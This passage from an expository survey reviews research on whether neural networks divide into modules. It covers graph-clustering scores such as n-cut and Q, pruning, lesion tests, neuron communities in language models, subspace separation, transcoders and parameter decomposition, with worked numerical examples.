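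They trained nine networks with one to three hidden layers until every answer was right. Then they measured how strongly each input was wired to each output:

strength from input to output = sum, over all paths between them, of the absolute weights along the path multiplied together

In the three networks with one hidden layer, the paths that the task didn't need were significantly weaker than the paths it did. In the six deeper networks, Patil and colleagues found no significant difference. Each comparison used only four numbers per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it would probably have detected a clean division of the network into two parts.

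Since the deeper networks gave only right answers, any signals on the unneeded paths must have cancelled out or been too weak to change an answer. Like n-cut, the measure takes absolute values, so it can't detect cancellation. These networks may well have handled the two problems independently even though their wiring was thoroughly mixed.

Normally trained networks also used more neurons than necessary when they could have reused steps. In another problem, sixteen outputs depended on the same few intermediate results, and a network with hidden layers of three and two neurons could solve it. Wider networks spread the computation across nearly all their neurons.

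Patil and colleagues then pruned their networks much more gradually than Filan and colleagues had. First they removed the hidden neurons that seemed to matter least to the error, retrained the network and repeated. Once accuracy fell, they went back a step and removed fewer neurons at a time, until they couldn't remove even one. Then they did the same with individual weights. Removing weights alone was enough to separate the independent problems, but it usually failed to find the three reusable neurons in the first hidden layer of the network trained on the other problem, which removing neurons first made it possible to find.

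To find modules in what remains, Patil and colleagues group the neurons in each layer by which later neurons their signals can reach. Watanabe and colleagues similarly grouped neurons by their connections, but Patil and colleagues then join groups across layers. Two groups in neighbouring layers merge if at least 90% of the arcs leaving the earlier group go to the later one, and at least 90% of the arcs entering the later group come from the earlier one. For digit tasks, they lowered the threshold to 60%. The resulting modules can run through several layers and have dense arcs inside, as the ordinary criterion requires.

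When the task was to name two digits shown side by side, with separate outputs for each, 33 of 36 networks split into two completely unconnected modules. These networks still had to match an accuracy of 99%, so separate modules are sufficient for this task.

The modules found after pruning may not have existed in the original network, because every round of retraining changes the remaining weights. Patil and colleagues also tried 70 combinations of pruning speeds for each network and kept the sparsest result. The method is better suited to finding how a task can be divided than to measuring how an ordinary network divides it.

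Even then, the answer isn't unique. On a logic problem with five levels, networks that were deep enough recovered the parts Patil and colleagues had in mind, while shallower ones merged the later parts into a single module. In many of the failed attempts, the network had found a different, less efficient set of parts that computes the same function. On a harder digit task, in which three logical functions used the values of both digits, the middle layers usually did not split into separate modules, even in the deepest networks.

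### Searching by Q without cutting across modules

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) considered spectral clustering impractical for large networks because it requires computing eigenvectors and knowing the number of groups in advance. They started instead from the Louvain algorithm, a fast search for a grouping with high Q that determines the number of groups itself. It moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats.

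Louvain tends to cut long modules into pieces. Suppose a network has twelve layers of four neurons, in which the left pairs form one track and the right pairs another, with arcs of strength 1 within each track and none between them. The tracks are clearly two modules, and grouping the neurons by track gives a Q of 0.50. But cutting both tracks across the middle gives four groups and a Q of 0.66, because the cut loses only 8 of the 88 arcs while the share of strength expected inside the groups by chance falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A search for the highest Q would therefore split both modules.

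For two tracks wired as evenly as these, this happens once there are five or more weight matrices. The networks of Soligo and colleagues have only three, but Louvain still split their modules. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the baseline in Q, which assumes that an arc could join any two neurons. A module in a layered network has arcs only between neighbouring layers, so it looks sparse by that standard. They also found a problem at the input, where one neuron often feeds many others. Louvain treats these neurons as a dense group, although the group spans a single weight matrix and may include neurons from different modules.

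Their version runs Louvain without the input neurons and afterwards puts each input neuron in the group to which it has the strongest connection. Then it merges neighbouring groups for as long as merging raises the sum of two scores. One is isolation, averaged over the groups:

isolation = strength inside the group ÷ (strength inside + strength leaving)

The other score measures how well the groups agree with a second set, which the Louvain algorithm finds by linking neurons that tend to be active together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random groupings score about 0.

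Soligo and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned by trial and reward to move around a grid. With the settings that produced the most modular networks, isolation rose from 0.80 under ordinary Louvain to 0.95, and agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.83. With the settings that produced the least modular ones, agreement rose only from 0.17 to 0.24.

These gains are overstated because the merging step chooses merges that raise these same two scores. Leaving out the input neurons is a fairer test because it doesn't use either score. By itself, it raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.49 in the most modular networks and lowered it slightly in the least modular ones. Still, the merged groups match the modules visible in drawings of the networks much better than Louvain's fragments do.

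Soligo and colleagues trained these networks with a penalty on long connections, so the results don't show how modular an ordinary network is. But they do show that a search for the highest Q can miss clear modules. A poor result from standard Louvain is therefore weak evidence that a layered network has no modules.

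## Whether strongly connected groups do distinct jobs

The groups scored so far are structural modules, because only their connections define them. A functional module is a group of neurons that does a distinct job, such as recognising one of two digits in an image. The search for natural modules would be useful if structural modules were usually functional too.

*Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2024) takes four properties of a functional module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind and a later refinement of it. A functional module does one part of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, keeps working when another module fails, and has limited access to information outside itself. Having few incoming arcs is directly relevant only to the last property, and even then one arc can carry a number that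 changes everything the group does. A well-separated group could also do two unrelated jobs, or only half of one job.

### Disabling groups and finding what excites them

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups of neurons found by spectral clustering do distinct jobs in image classifiers. They divided the smaller networks into 16 groups and the ImageNet networks into 32, then split each group by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

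The researchers reasoned that a piece of a functional module should be important and coherent, meaning that its neurons deal with the same thing. To test importance, they disabled each piece and measured how much accuracy the network lost on test images. To test coherence, they checked whether disabling the piece hurt some classes of image much more than others. They also checked whether a single image could excite the whole piece, using a program that adjusted an image's pixels to make the piece's total response as large as possible.

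Hod and colleagues compare a piece's result x with the average μ of its random sets by calculating 2x/(x + μ), then average this over all the pieces. The table converts their averages back into the ratio x/μ, so 1 means the pieces did the same as random sets. The table covers groups found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Accuracy lost | Unevenness of the loss across classes | Response to the best image |
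|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.28 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.52 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not given | not given | 1.13 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.92 | not given |

In three of the five networks with lesion results, disabling a typical group did less damage than disabling random neurons. But Hod and colleagues also ranked each group among its comparison sets of random neurons, and every kind of network they lesioned had more highly important groups than chance would produce. Both results can be true if a few groups matter a great deal and most matter little.

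Importance is also weak evidence of a distinct job. The random sets match each piece in size and layer but not in connection strength, so a piece containing the most strongly connected neurons in its layer could look important regardless of what it did.

Disabling a group usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than disabling random neurons did, which is evidence against groups specialising in one class, such as recognising sevens. There was more support for the idea that neurons in a group share input features. By rank, groups responded to a single image more strongly than chance would predict, although the typical advantage was at most 13%. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups do coherent sub-tasks that aren't tied to particular classes. They recommend the method for picking out groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group's job is.

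### Two modules with a controlled number of links

The groups that clustering finds in ordinary networks are poorly separated, often with half or more of their arc strength leaving the group, so it wouldn't be surprising if they didn't specialise. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by building the modules themselves, two per network, with 25 neurons each. The networks were recurrent, which means they ran for several time steps and neurons could send signals back to one another, so every neuron in a module could connect to every other. The researchers varied the number of links between the modules from one to all 625 in each direction.

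Each module received an image of one digit. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to name the digit given to one particular module. Otherwise, it had to name the other digit. The modules could therefore divide the work almost completely. Each could recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

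- They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from the output of one module.
- They silenced one module and measured how well a classifier trained on both modules could still name each digit.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

A network scored 1 if each module was linked only to its own digit, and 0 if both modules were linked equally to both digits.

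All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and then rose sharply as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. For these networks, Q depends only on p, the share of possible links between the modules that are present:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 links in each direction, and a single link in each direction gives 0.498. Modules that barely specialise and modules that clearly do can therefore have similar Q values. The two tracks in the twelve-neuron network have a Q of 0.41, so on this evidence they could easily be too closely connected to do different jobs.

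The network needed to pass one bit, and 69 links can carry far more than that at every time step. Nothing in training discouraged the modules from using the spare capacity. Béna and Goodman found that a scarcity of links or neurons encouraged specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and appeared mainly when a module had too few neurons to recognise two digits alone. Making the two digits more likely to be equal prevented specialisation, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other.

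Specialisation also changed while the network was running, and in networks with many links it dropped as soon as the modules communicated. Under these measures, a module that receives the identity of the other digit counts as less specialised, even if the other module did all the work of recognising it. Some of the measured lack of specialisation may therefore reflect where information ends up rather than which module produced it.

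The experiment shows that modules can be densely connected inside, with few links between them, without specialising. It is weaker evidence about natural modules, because the researchers imposed the boundaries. A boundary that forms during training may form because the neurons on either side do different things.

Designers of mixture-of-experts models also have to encourage useful specialisation. *EMO* (2026) describes a model trained so that all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Subsets of its experts came to specialise in subject areas instead of surface patterns in the text, although nobody had labelled the subjects.

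### Two meanings of a neuron's job

A neuron's job could mean what it responds to or what effect it has. Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier both respond to a closed loop at the top of the image, but one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 4. They do the same job if we look upstream, towards the input, but different jobs if we look downstream, towards the output.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. For every pair of neurons in the same layer, they calculated four kinds of similarity:

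- *Covariance* (upstream): how much the two activations vary together across images.
- *Input sensitivity* (upstream): whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both neurons.
- *Output sensitivity* (downstream): whether small changes to the two neurons affect the same outputs.
- *Loss Hessian* (downstream): how much the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other.

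They used each measure with and without rescaling, which made eight versions. For each version, they treated the similarities as arc strengths and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. They had expected all the versions to give broadly consistent results. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training reduced it only slightly. So no grouping of these neurons, including one based on weights, could match both kinds of functional module well.

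This may help explain why Hod and colleagues found pieces that shared input features but had no special connection to particular classes. But the evidence comes from small networks on one task, and Lange and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whether recognising MNIST digits has a modular solution.

Filan and colleagues found that dropout makes networks easier to divide but left open why, and Lange and colleagues offer an explanation. In their experiments, dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did and hardly changed the number of groups, although they had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that a copy can take over when training switches one off. If the same thing happens in the networks of Filan and colleagues, a lower n-cut there is partly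 a sign of redundancy. A group of near-copies may well do a single job, but an interpreter would learn little from it about how the network breaks its task into parts.

### Weights and the information they carry

A more basic objection to structural modules is that weights are a poor guide to how much information passes between neurons. The graph leaves out biases, which can keep a neuron inactive, and even a connection that is in use may carry very little information. Suppose a neuron reacts only to whether an incoming signal is above zero. If the signal is above zero for half of all inputs, it gives the neuron one bit of information per input, as much as a coin toss. If it is above zero for nine inputs in ten, it gives only 0.47 bits, although the weight can be the same in both cases.

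Mutual information seems a natural replacement. It is the average number of bits that one learns about the activity of group C by observing group B:

I(B; C) = sum over all values b and c of P(b) × P(c given b) × log₂[P(c given b) / P(c)]

But two groups can share information even if no signals pass between them. Imagine a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast many of the shadows in its training pictures, so the two counts tend to rise and fall together. Even if the network computes them in two tracks with no connections between them, the tracks will have high mutual information. In the extreme case, where half the pictures contain one duck and its shadow and the other half contain neither, their mutual information is one bit. A method that groups neurons because they are active together would tend to merge the two tracks.

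Subtracting the information that both groups share with the input doesn't solve the problem. The input determines everything that happens later in the network, so the subtraction always leaves zero, even if one group divides a number by three and another uses the result.

One proposed solution is to intervene. The analyst first runs the network on a set of inputs and records how often group B takes each value. In a second run, the analyst sets B to values drawn from that record without regard to the input, and observes how C responds. The formula stays the same except for the conditional probabilities:

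exchange from B to C = sum over all values b and c of P(b) × P(c given do(b)) × log₂[P(c given do(b)) / P(c)]

Here, do(b) means the analyst has set B to b. Changing the duck count has no effect on the shadow track, so each probability equals P(c), the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and the measure correctly gives no exchange. If C uses the result of B's division, C changes along with B and the measure is positive. A neuron that never activates has only one recorded value, so it adds nothing to the measure, however large its outgoing weights are. Unlike n-cut, the measure also stays the same when someone rescales a ReLU's weights, because rescaling changes the scale of B's values but not how often they occur or how C responds to them.

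Researchers proposed this interventional mutual information without proof that it was the right measure, and had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They were unsure which values to give B, and how to treat groups that span several layers and send signals in both directions. Setting B without regard to the input can also produce combinations of activity that never occur in normal use, and C's response to those may be misleading. Finally, the formula scores one group's effect on another, but a search for modules has to compare many partitions. Each partition would need its own set of runs, so they expected a full search to take far too much computation for a real network.

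As Filan and colleagues pointed out, weights still have the advantage that one can analyse them without choosing a data distribution. In an analysis that depends on data, a group that processes Greek would appear to exchange nothing if all the test inputs were in English. The duck and shadow tracks would look less related in pictures taken on cloudy days.

Hod and colleagues also built the graph from correlations between activations, and found no clear difference overall between these groups and the weight-based ones. Their CIFAR-10 networks were an exception. In those, a single image could excite the activation-based groups about twice as strongly as random sets of neurons. The weight-based groups did worse than random sets when the whole network was grouped at once, and only slightly better when each layer was grouped separately. But this comparison favours the activation-based groups,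 since neurons that tend to respond together should be easy to excite together.

Weights have an advantage only for finding groups. Anyone who wants to learn what a group does still has to run the network, as Hod and colleagues did on test images. It therefore makes sense to use weights to suggest candidate groups, then test them with interventions.

### Groups that are active together in language models

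Most researchers who look for groups of neurons in language models accept that their methods depend on data. They identify groups from the neurons' activity or influence on predictions, then disable the groups to see what changes.

An early example is *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They studied T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts. In T5, they divided each layer's feedforward neurons into 16 groups using a method based on correlations between neurons, without changing what the model computes. They then rated every neuron on 576 yes-or-no tests. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 recognising correct facts, and 8 came from language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

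A group counted as a functional expert if it contained significantly more of the best neurons for a kind of test than expected by chance. For the language tasks, 12.0% of T5's groups qualified, compared with 0.7% of randomly formed groups. The figures for facts were 21.4% and 6.1%. For word senses, they were 33.8% and 25.2%, so random groups qualified almost as often.

Zhang and colleagues then added noise to the groups that ranked highest on four of the language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all the groups, reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons did less damage once the share was above 6%, which the researchers take as a sign that neurons in a group cooperate. But accuracy also fell on five data sets that weren't used to choose the groups. The experiment shows that the groups matter for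 tasks of this general kind, but not that each group has a distinct job.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the groups through training. The ranking of groups by performance on each test settled after about 15% of the training steps, compared with about 75% for individual neurons. The ranking of random groups settled more slowly than that of the real groups, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers conclude that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and then learns the finer functions of its neurons.

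*Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural Representation* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2025) rebuilds language models as communicating groups of neurons, mainly to compress them, and doesn't test whether an ordinary model's groups do distinct jobs. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 or 20 modules and infers their functions from text that strongly activates them. With 10 modules, one covers programming in general, but with 20 it splits into narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. The number of jobs one finds therefore depends on how many groups one asks for, as with n-cut.

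In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether jobs are distinct. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and kept the top 0.1%.

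Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. They then measured how far accuracy on the second task fell.

| Domain of the neurons | Drop in accuracy, other tasks in the domain | Drop in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
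|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damage to the neurons for one domain left the other domains largely intact, which is strong evidence of functional modules. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary within a domain probably doesn't explain the result.

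But the separation isn't complete. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would share only about 0.1% of their members, so an overlap of 3.0% between domains is far above chance. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks, and some of the shared neurons may be of this kind.

Han and colleagues chose the tasks in advance, so they could find only modules for jobs they had thought of. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text. For each text, they estimated how much every feedforward neuron influenced the prediction of the next token and kept the top five in each layer. They linked two neurons if both were kept for the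 same texts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a relative of the Louvain algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

They tested the communities on another ten million texts. A community passed on a text if removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing almost all the other feedforward neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. Removing all the feedforward neurons in those layers also had to affect the prediction, since otherwise keeping the community would not explain why the prediction changed little.

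One community of six neurons in six layers makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed it, the probability of the model's preferred next word changed by 0.42 on average, but removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They also tried keeping only these six of the feedforward neurons in the six layers, plus four that rank among the top five in their layers for more than a fifth of all texts. Removing the other 86,006 changed the probability by only 0.08. Other communities complete fixed phrases, close brackets, copy names from earlier in the text or add numbers.

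Communities differ in how much they depend on a single neuron. The neurons in the "an" community do one simple job and can largely replace one another, and removing any one of them made almost no difference. But in a community that copies words from the context, removing a single neuron severely disrupted the prediction.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues warn that failing to find a community doesn't mean none exists. They examined only the last token of each text, and at each setting their algorithm could put a neuron in only one community. Some jobs may be spread over combinations of many neurons, which no grouping of single neurons would capture.

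Neither Han and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by the strength of the arcs between them. Most of the reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found lie in the same middle and late layers, and feedforward neurons within a layer have no arcs to one another. These groups are good candidates for functional modules, but an analyst would have to measure their connections to find out whether they are also structural modules.

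## What changes when the nodes are not neurons

Every graph so far has treated a neuron, or a channel of neurons, as the smallest unit. This is a problem if one neuron serves several functions, because connections for its other functions will cross the group boundary whichever group it is placed in. One function can also be spread over many neurons that also do other things. Two computations in a network could then be perfectly separate even though every partition of its neurons scores badly.

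### Two computations that share every neuron

Suppose a network receives two unrelated numbers, a and b, and has to double each of them. It has two hidden neurons with no nonlinear function, and every weight is 1 or −1:

h₁ = a − b and h₂ = a + b

first output = h₁ + h₂ = 2a

second output = h₂ − h₁ = 2b

Both inputs feed both hidden neurons, and both hidden neurons feed both outputs, all with strength 1. This is a complete bipartite graph, so no partition of it has a Q above 0. Grouping a, h₁ and the first output against the rest gives an n-cut of 1, no better than chance. Disabling a neuron doesn't separate the two computations either. If a is 3 and b is 5, the hidden neurons have values −2 and 8, and the outputs are 6 and 10. Disabling h₁ makes both outputs 8, so both are wrong.

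Now describe the hidden layer with two different numbers:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2 × a

u₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = √2 × b

This rotates the hidden layer's coordinates by 45 degrees. The first output is √2 × u₁ and the second is √2 × u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are the nodes, the graph has four arcs of strength 1.41, forming two disconnected chains. The n-cut is 0 and Q is 0.5, the highest possible for two groups. Setting u₁ to zero makes the first output 0 and leaves the second at 10.

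Rotating the coordinates of a linear network can make a tangled network cleanly divided, or a cleanly divided one tangled, without changing what it computes. For such a network, a modularity score computed on neurons depends as much on the choice of coordinates as on the network.

A nonlinear function limits this freedom. If h₁ and h₂ are ReLUs, the −2 becomes 0, so the hidden layer holds 0 and 8, and u₁ is 5.66. If b is 1 instead of 5, the hidden layer holds 2 and 4, the ReLUs change nothing, and u₁ is 4.24. So u₁ now depends on b, although a is 3 in both cases. A rotation can pass through a matrix multiplication, but not through a function applied to each neuron separately. The residual stream of a transformer has no such function, so rotating it leaves every virtual weight unchanged. A feedforward layer's neurons do have one, so their axes are not arbitrary.

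Rotations also can't give a layer more nodes than it has neurons, and a network may need more. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. Five features can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then produces 31% of its signal along each neighbouring direction. If usually only one feature is active at a time, ReLUs with suitable biases can filter out these unwanted signals. But any two coordinates for this layer will mix the five features.

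### Separating functions into subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity, such as the line along u₁. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether networks that look tangled neuron by neuron have separate subspaces for separate functions. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix M and split the result into three blocks:

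M × h = [block for function A, block for function B, remainder]

The comparison covers three kinds of matrix. The strictest only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs wholly to one block. The next allows any rotation. The loosest allows any invertible matrix, but limits how much more it can stretch some directions than others.

How the researchers train M depends on the network. Recurrent networks have tasks with known answers, so they train M together with two linear readouts, one that must give task A's answers from block A alone and one that must give task B's answers from block B alone. For pretrained models, they use pairs of inputs that share one property but not the other. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, making 640,000 images. Training moves images of the same scene close together in the content block and images in the same style close together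 in the style block, while pushing other images apart. For language models, they pair a sentence with a paraphrase, which shares its meaning, or with a sentence that has the same grammatical template but different words, which shares its syntax.

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate when one ablates (removes) subspaces. But they ran ablations only on the recurrent networks, and name ablation in the image and language models as a next step. In the recurrent networks, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back into neuron activity and let the network carry on. They then calculated

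double dissociation = smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy − larger of the two unintended losses

and counted negative results as 0. A score of 1 would mean that removing each block destroys its own task and leaves the other untouched.

One set of recurrent networks had learned eleven tasks. The researchers compared two tasks with nothing in common, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some of these networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped curve. Another ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Each of these networks had 256 neurons.

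For the image and language models, the researchers looked at a given input's nearest neighbors in each block. The table shows their results for the image model Swin-Base and the language model GPT-2 XL alongside the double dissociation scores.

| Matrix | Softplus, eleven tasks | Tanh, eleven tasks | Tanh, motion and colour | Swin-Base: style, content | GPT-2 XL: syntax, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
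| Reordering neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 0.85, 0.48 |
| Any invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 16.1, 5.3 | 0.95, 0.79 |

For Swin-Base, 16.1 means that an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block included 16.1 times as many images of the same style as its neighbours in the content block did. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For GPT-2 XL, the figures are the share of correct matches lost by searching the wrong block, so 0 means no separation.

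The tanh networks support the paper's title best. Sorting neurons by how much their activity varied in each task gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment raised it to 0.08, while a rotation gave 0.37. In the motion and colour networks, rotations failed too, and only the least constrained kind of matrix worked. Before any ablation, these networks were 87% accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion, about the same as guessing, and 84% on colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion.

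Removing the remainder lowered accuracy to 72% on both tasks. Both therefore need something outside the two blocks, so the network doesn't divide into two independent halves.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough matrix could separate anything. On the motion and colour networks, random matrices that stretched space as much as the trained ones scored 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The properly trained matrices scored 0.26 in the same test. The method failed, as it should have, when one of the eleven tasks included another or when two tasks shared their core computation. In those cases, no setting scored above about 0.05.

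The results vary between models, too. Most families of image model behaved like Swin-Base, but the ResNets hardly separated. ResNet-50 reached a ratio of only 1.2 for both style and content, even with the loosest matrix. In Pythia 410M, a smaller language model, reordering neurons already gave 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning, so single neurons there are at least partly specialised.

I would put more weight on the ablations than on the image and language results, and the motion and colour networks give a reason.

 

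The researchers found a single direction in those networks that accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information can be easy to read from a direction that the network doesn't depend on. The nearest-neighbour tests show only that one can read style and content, or syntax and meaning, from different subspaces.

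Even the ablations measure functions rather than connections. Scoring two subspaces as natural modules would require rewriting the weights in the new coordinates and comparing the strength of the arcs within blocks with the strength of those between them. In a network with nonlinear neurons, those new weights describe only part of how one block affects another. With the loosest matrices, stretching a coordinate also changes the strength of its arcs, much as rescaling a ReLU does. Some of the matrices for image models stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so the choice of units alone could make the arcs between blocks look weak. To use the method, someone must also name the two functions in advance.

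### Learned features as nodes

Researchers who don't want to name functions in advance can learn the nodes by training a transcoder. This is a second network that imitates a feedforward layer using many more units, only a few of which are active for any token. Each unit is a feature, which researchers hope stands for one recognisable thing. Because there can be more features than neurons, the method allows for superposition. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one depth can add to the output of several later layers, so a single node can act across much of the network.

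An arc between two features can be a fixed weight, like the virtual weights that Turner, Wu and Batson wrote out. More often, researchers draw an attribution graph, in which an arc estimates how much one feature's activity directly raised or lowered another's on a particular prompt. Each prompt has its own graph, so two groups that look separate on one prompt may be closely connected on another.

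Nobody appears to have published an n-cut or Q for a feature graph, with or without a shuffle test. Anyone who tried would have to choose how many features to learn. A larger transcoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, which changes both the number of nodes and the edges between them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) lists this feature splitting among the weaknesses of these methods.

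The transcoder's errors would also affect the score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a set of 16 million learned features replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Unless the analyst adds nodes for the error, whatever the features leave out has no arcs in the graph, and it could easily connect groups that look separate. In the twelve-neuron example, the arcs between the tracks have a total strength of 1.6 and the n-cut is 0.18. If the missing part carried another 1.6 between the tracks, the true n-cut would be 0.33.

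A transcoder computes its output differently from the layer it imitates, so even an accurate one gives the connections of a substitute network. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this mismatch a reason to divide up the weights themselves.

### Pieces of the weights as nodes

The weights of the doubling network can be divided into two components. One contains the weights leaving a and the weights entering the first output, and the other contains the remaining four weights. Each component uses both hidden neurons and spans both layers, but they share no weights. If b is zero, deleting the second component changes neither output. So the network has two clean parts, although they aren't groups of neurons.

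Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a way to find such components, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. A component is a complete set of values for the network's weights, most of which may be zero. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

- Added together, they equal the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed for any one input.
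- Each is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few directions and few layers.

For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. Components can overlap, so a single weight can be split among several of them.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks with known parts. In one, five features shared two dimensions, as in the pentagon. Ordinary methods of factoring a matrix can find at most two parts in this network, but this method found all five. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function, although some components also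 contained part of a second function. When they split the 50 neurons between two layers, the method found components that used neurons in both layers, but more of the components contained part of a second function.

Like a natural module, a component that spans layers contains the weights that connect its own parts. But the method selects components because one can remove most of them on a given input, and it defines no connections between them. It therefore provides no density of connections between components to compare with the density inside them.

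It also took too much compute for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the compute and avoided the shrinkage. Each of their subcomponents lies in one weight matrix and has rank one, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A separate function learns to predict which subcomponents matter for an input, and training checks the predictions by randomly weakening the others. Because each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, a mechanism spanning several layers is split into several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards.

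In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to a whole small language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. Besides weakening unneeded subcomponents at random, the training program searched for the combination that did the most damage. The method divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that were ever used, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so heads weren't the natural unit either.

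This version does have arcs. The activity of a subcomponent is the amount of its input direction present at that moment, and

arc from s to t = sensitivity of t's activity to s's activity × s's activity × importance of s on this prompt

The sensitivity measures only direct effects, because the calculation blocks every route through other subcomponents. It is also a slope at one point, so it can be misleading where the response is strongly curved, which Bushnaq and colleagues say happens in attention.

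The number of nodes in such a graph depends heavily on how one tests it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" with all the others switched off. They found six, which together gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The six form two separate pathways that meet only at the output, which would look like a nearly perfect division into modules.

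But when a program chose which of the other subcomponents to leave partly switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Requiring the graph to withstand this interference gave 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 in the same test. The graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first graph at the same positions. So a small graph with two tidy pathways can be a product of the pruning method, and any measurement of density should use graphs that pass the harder test.

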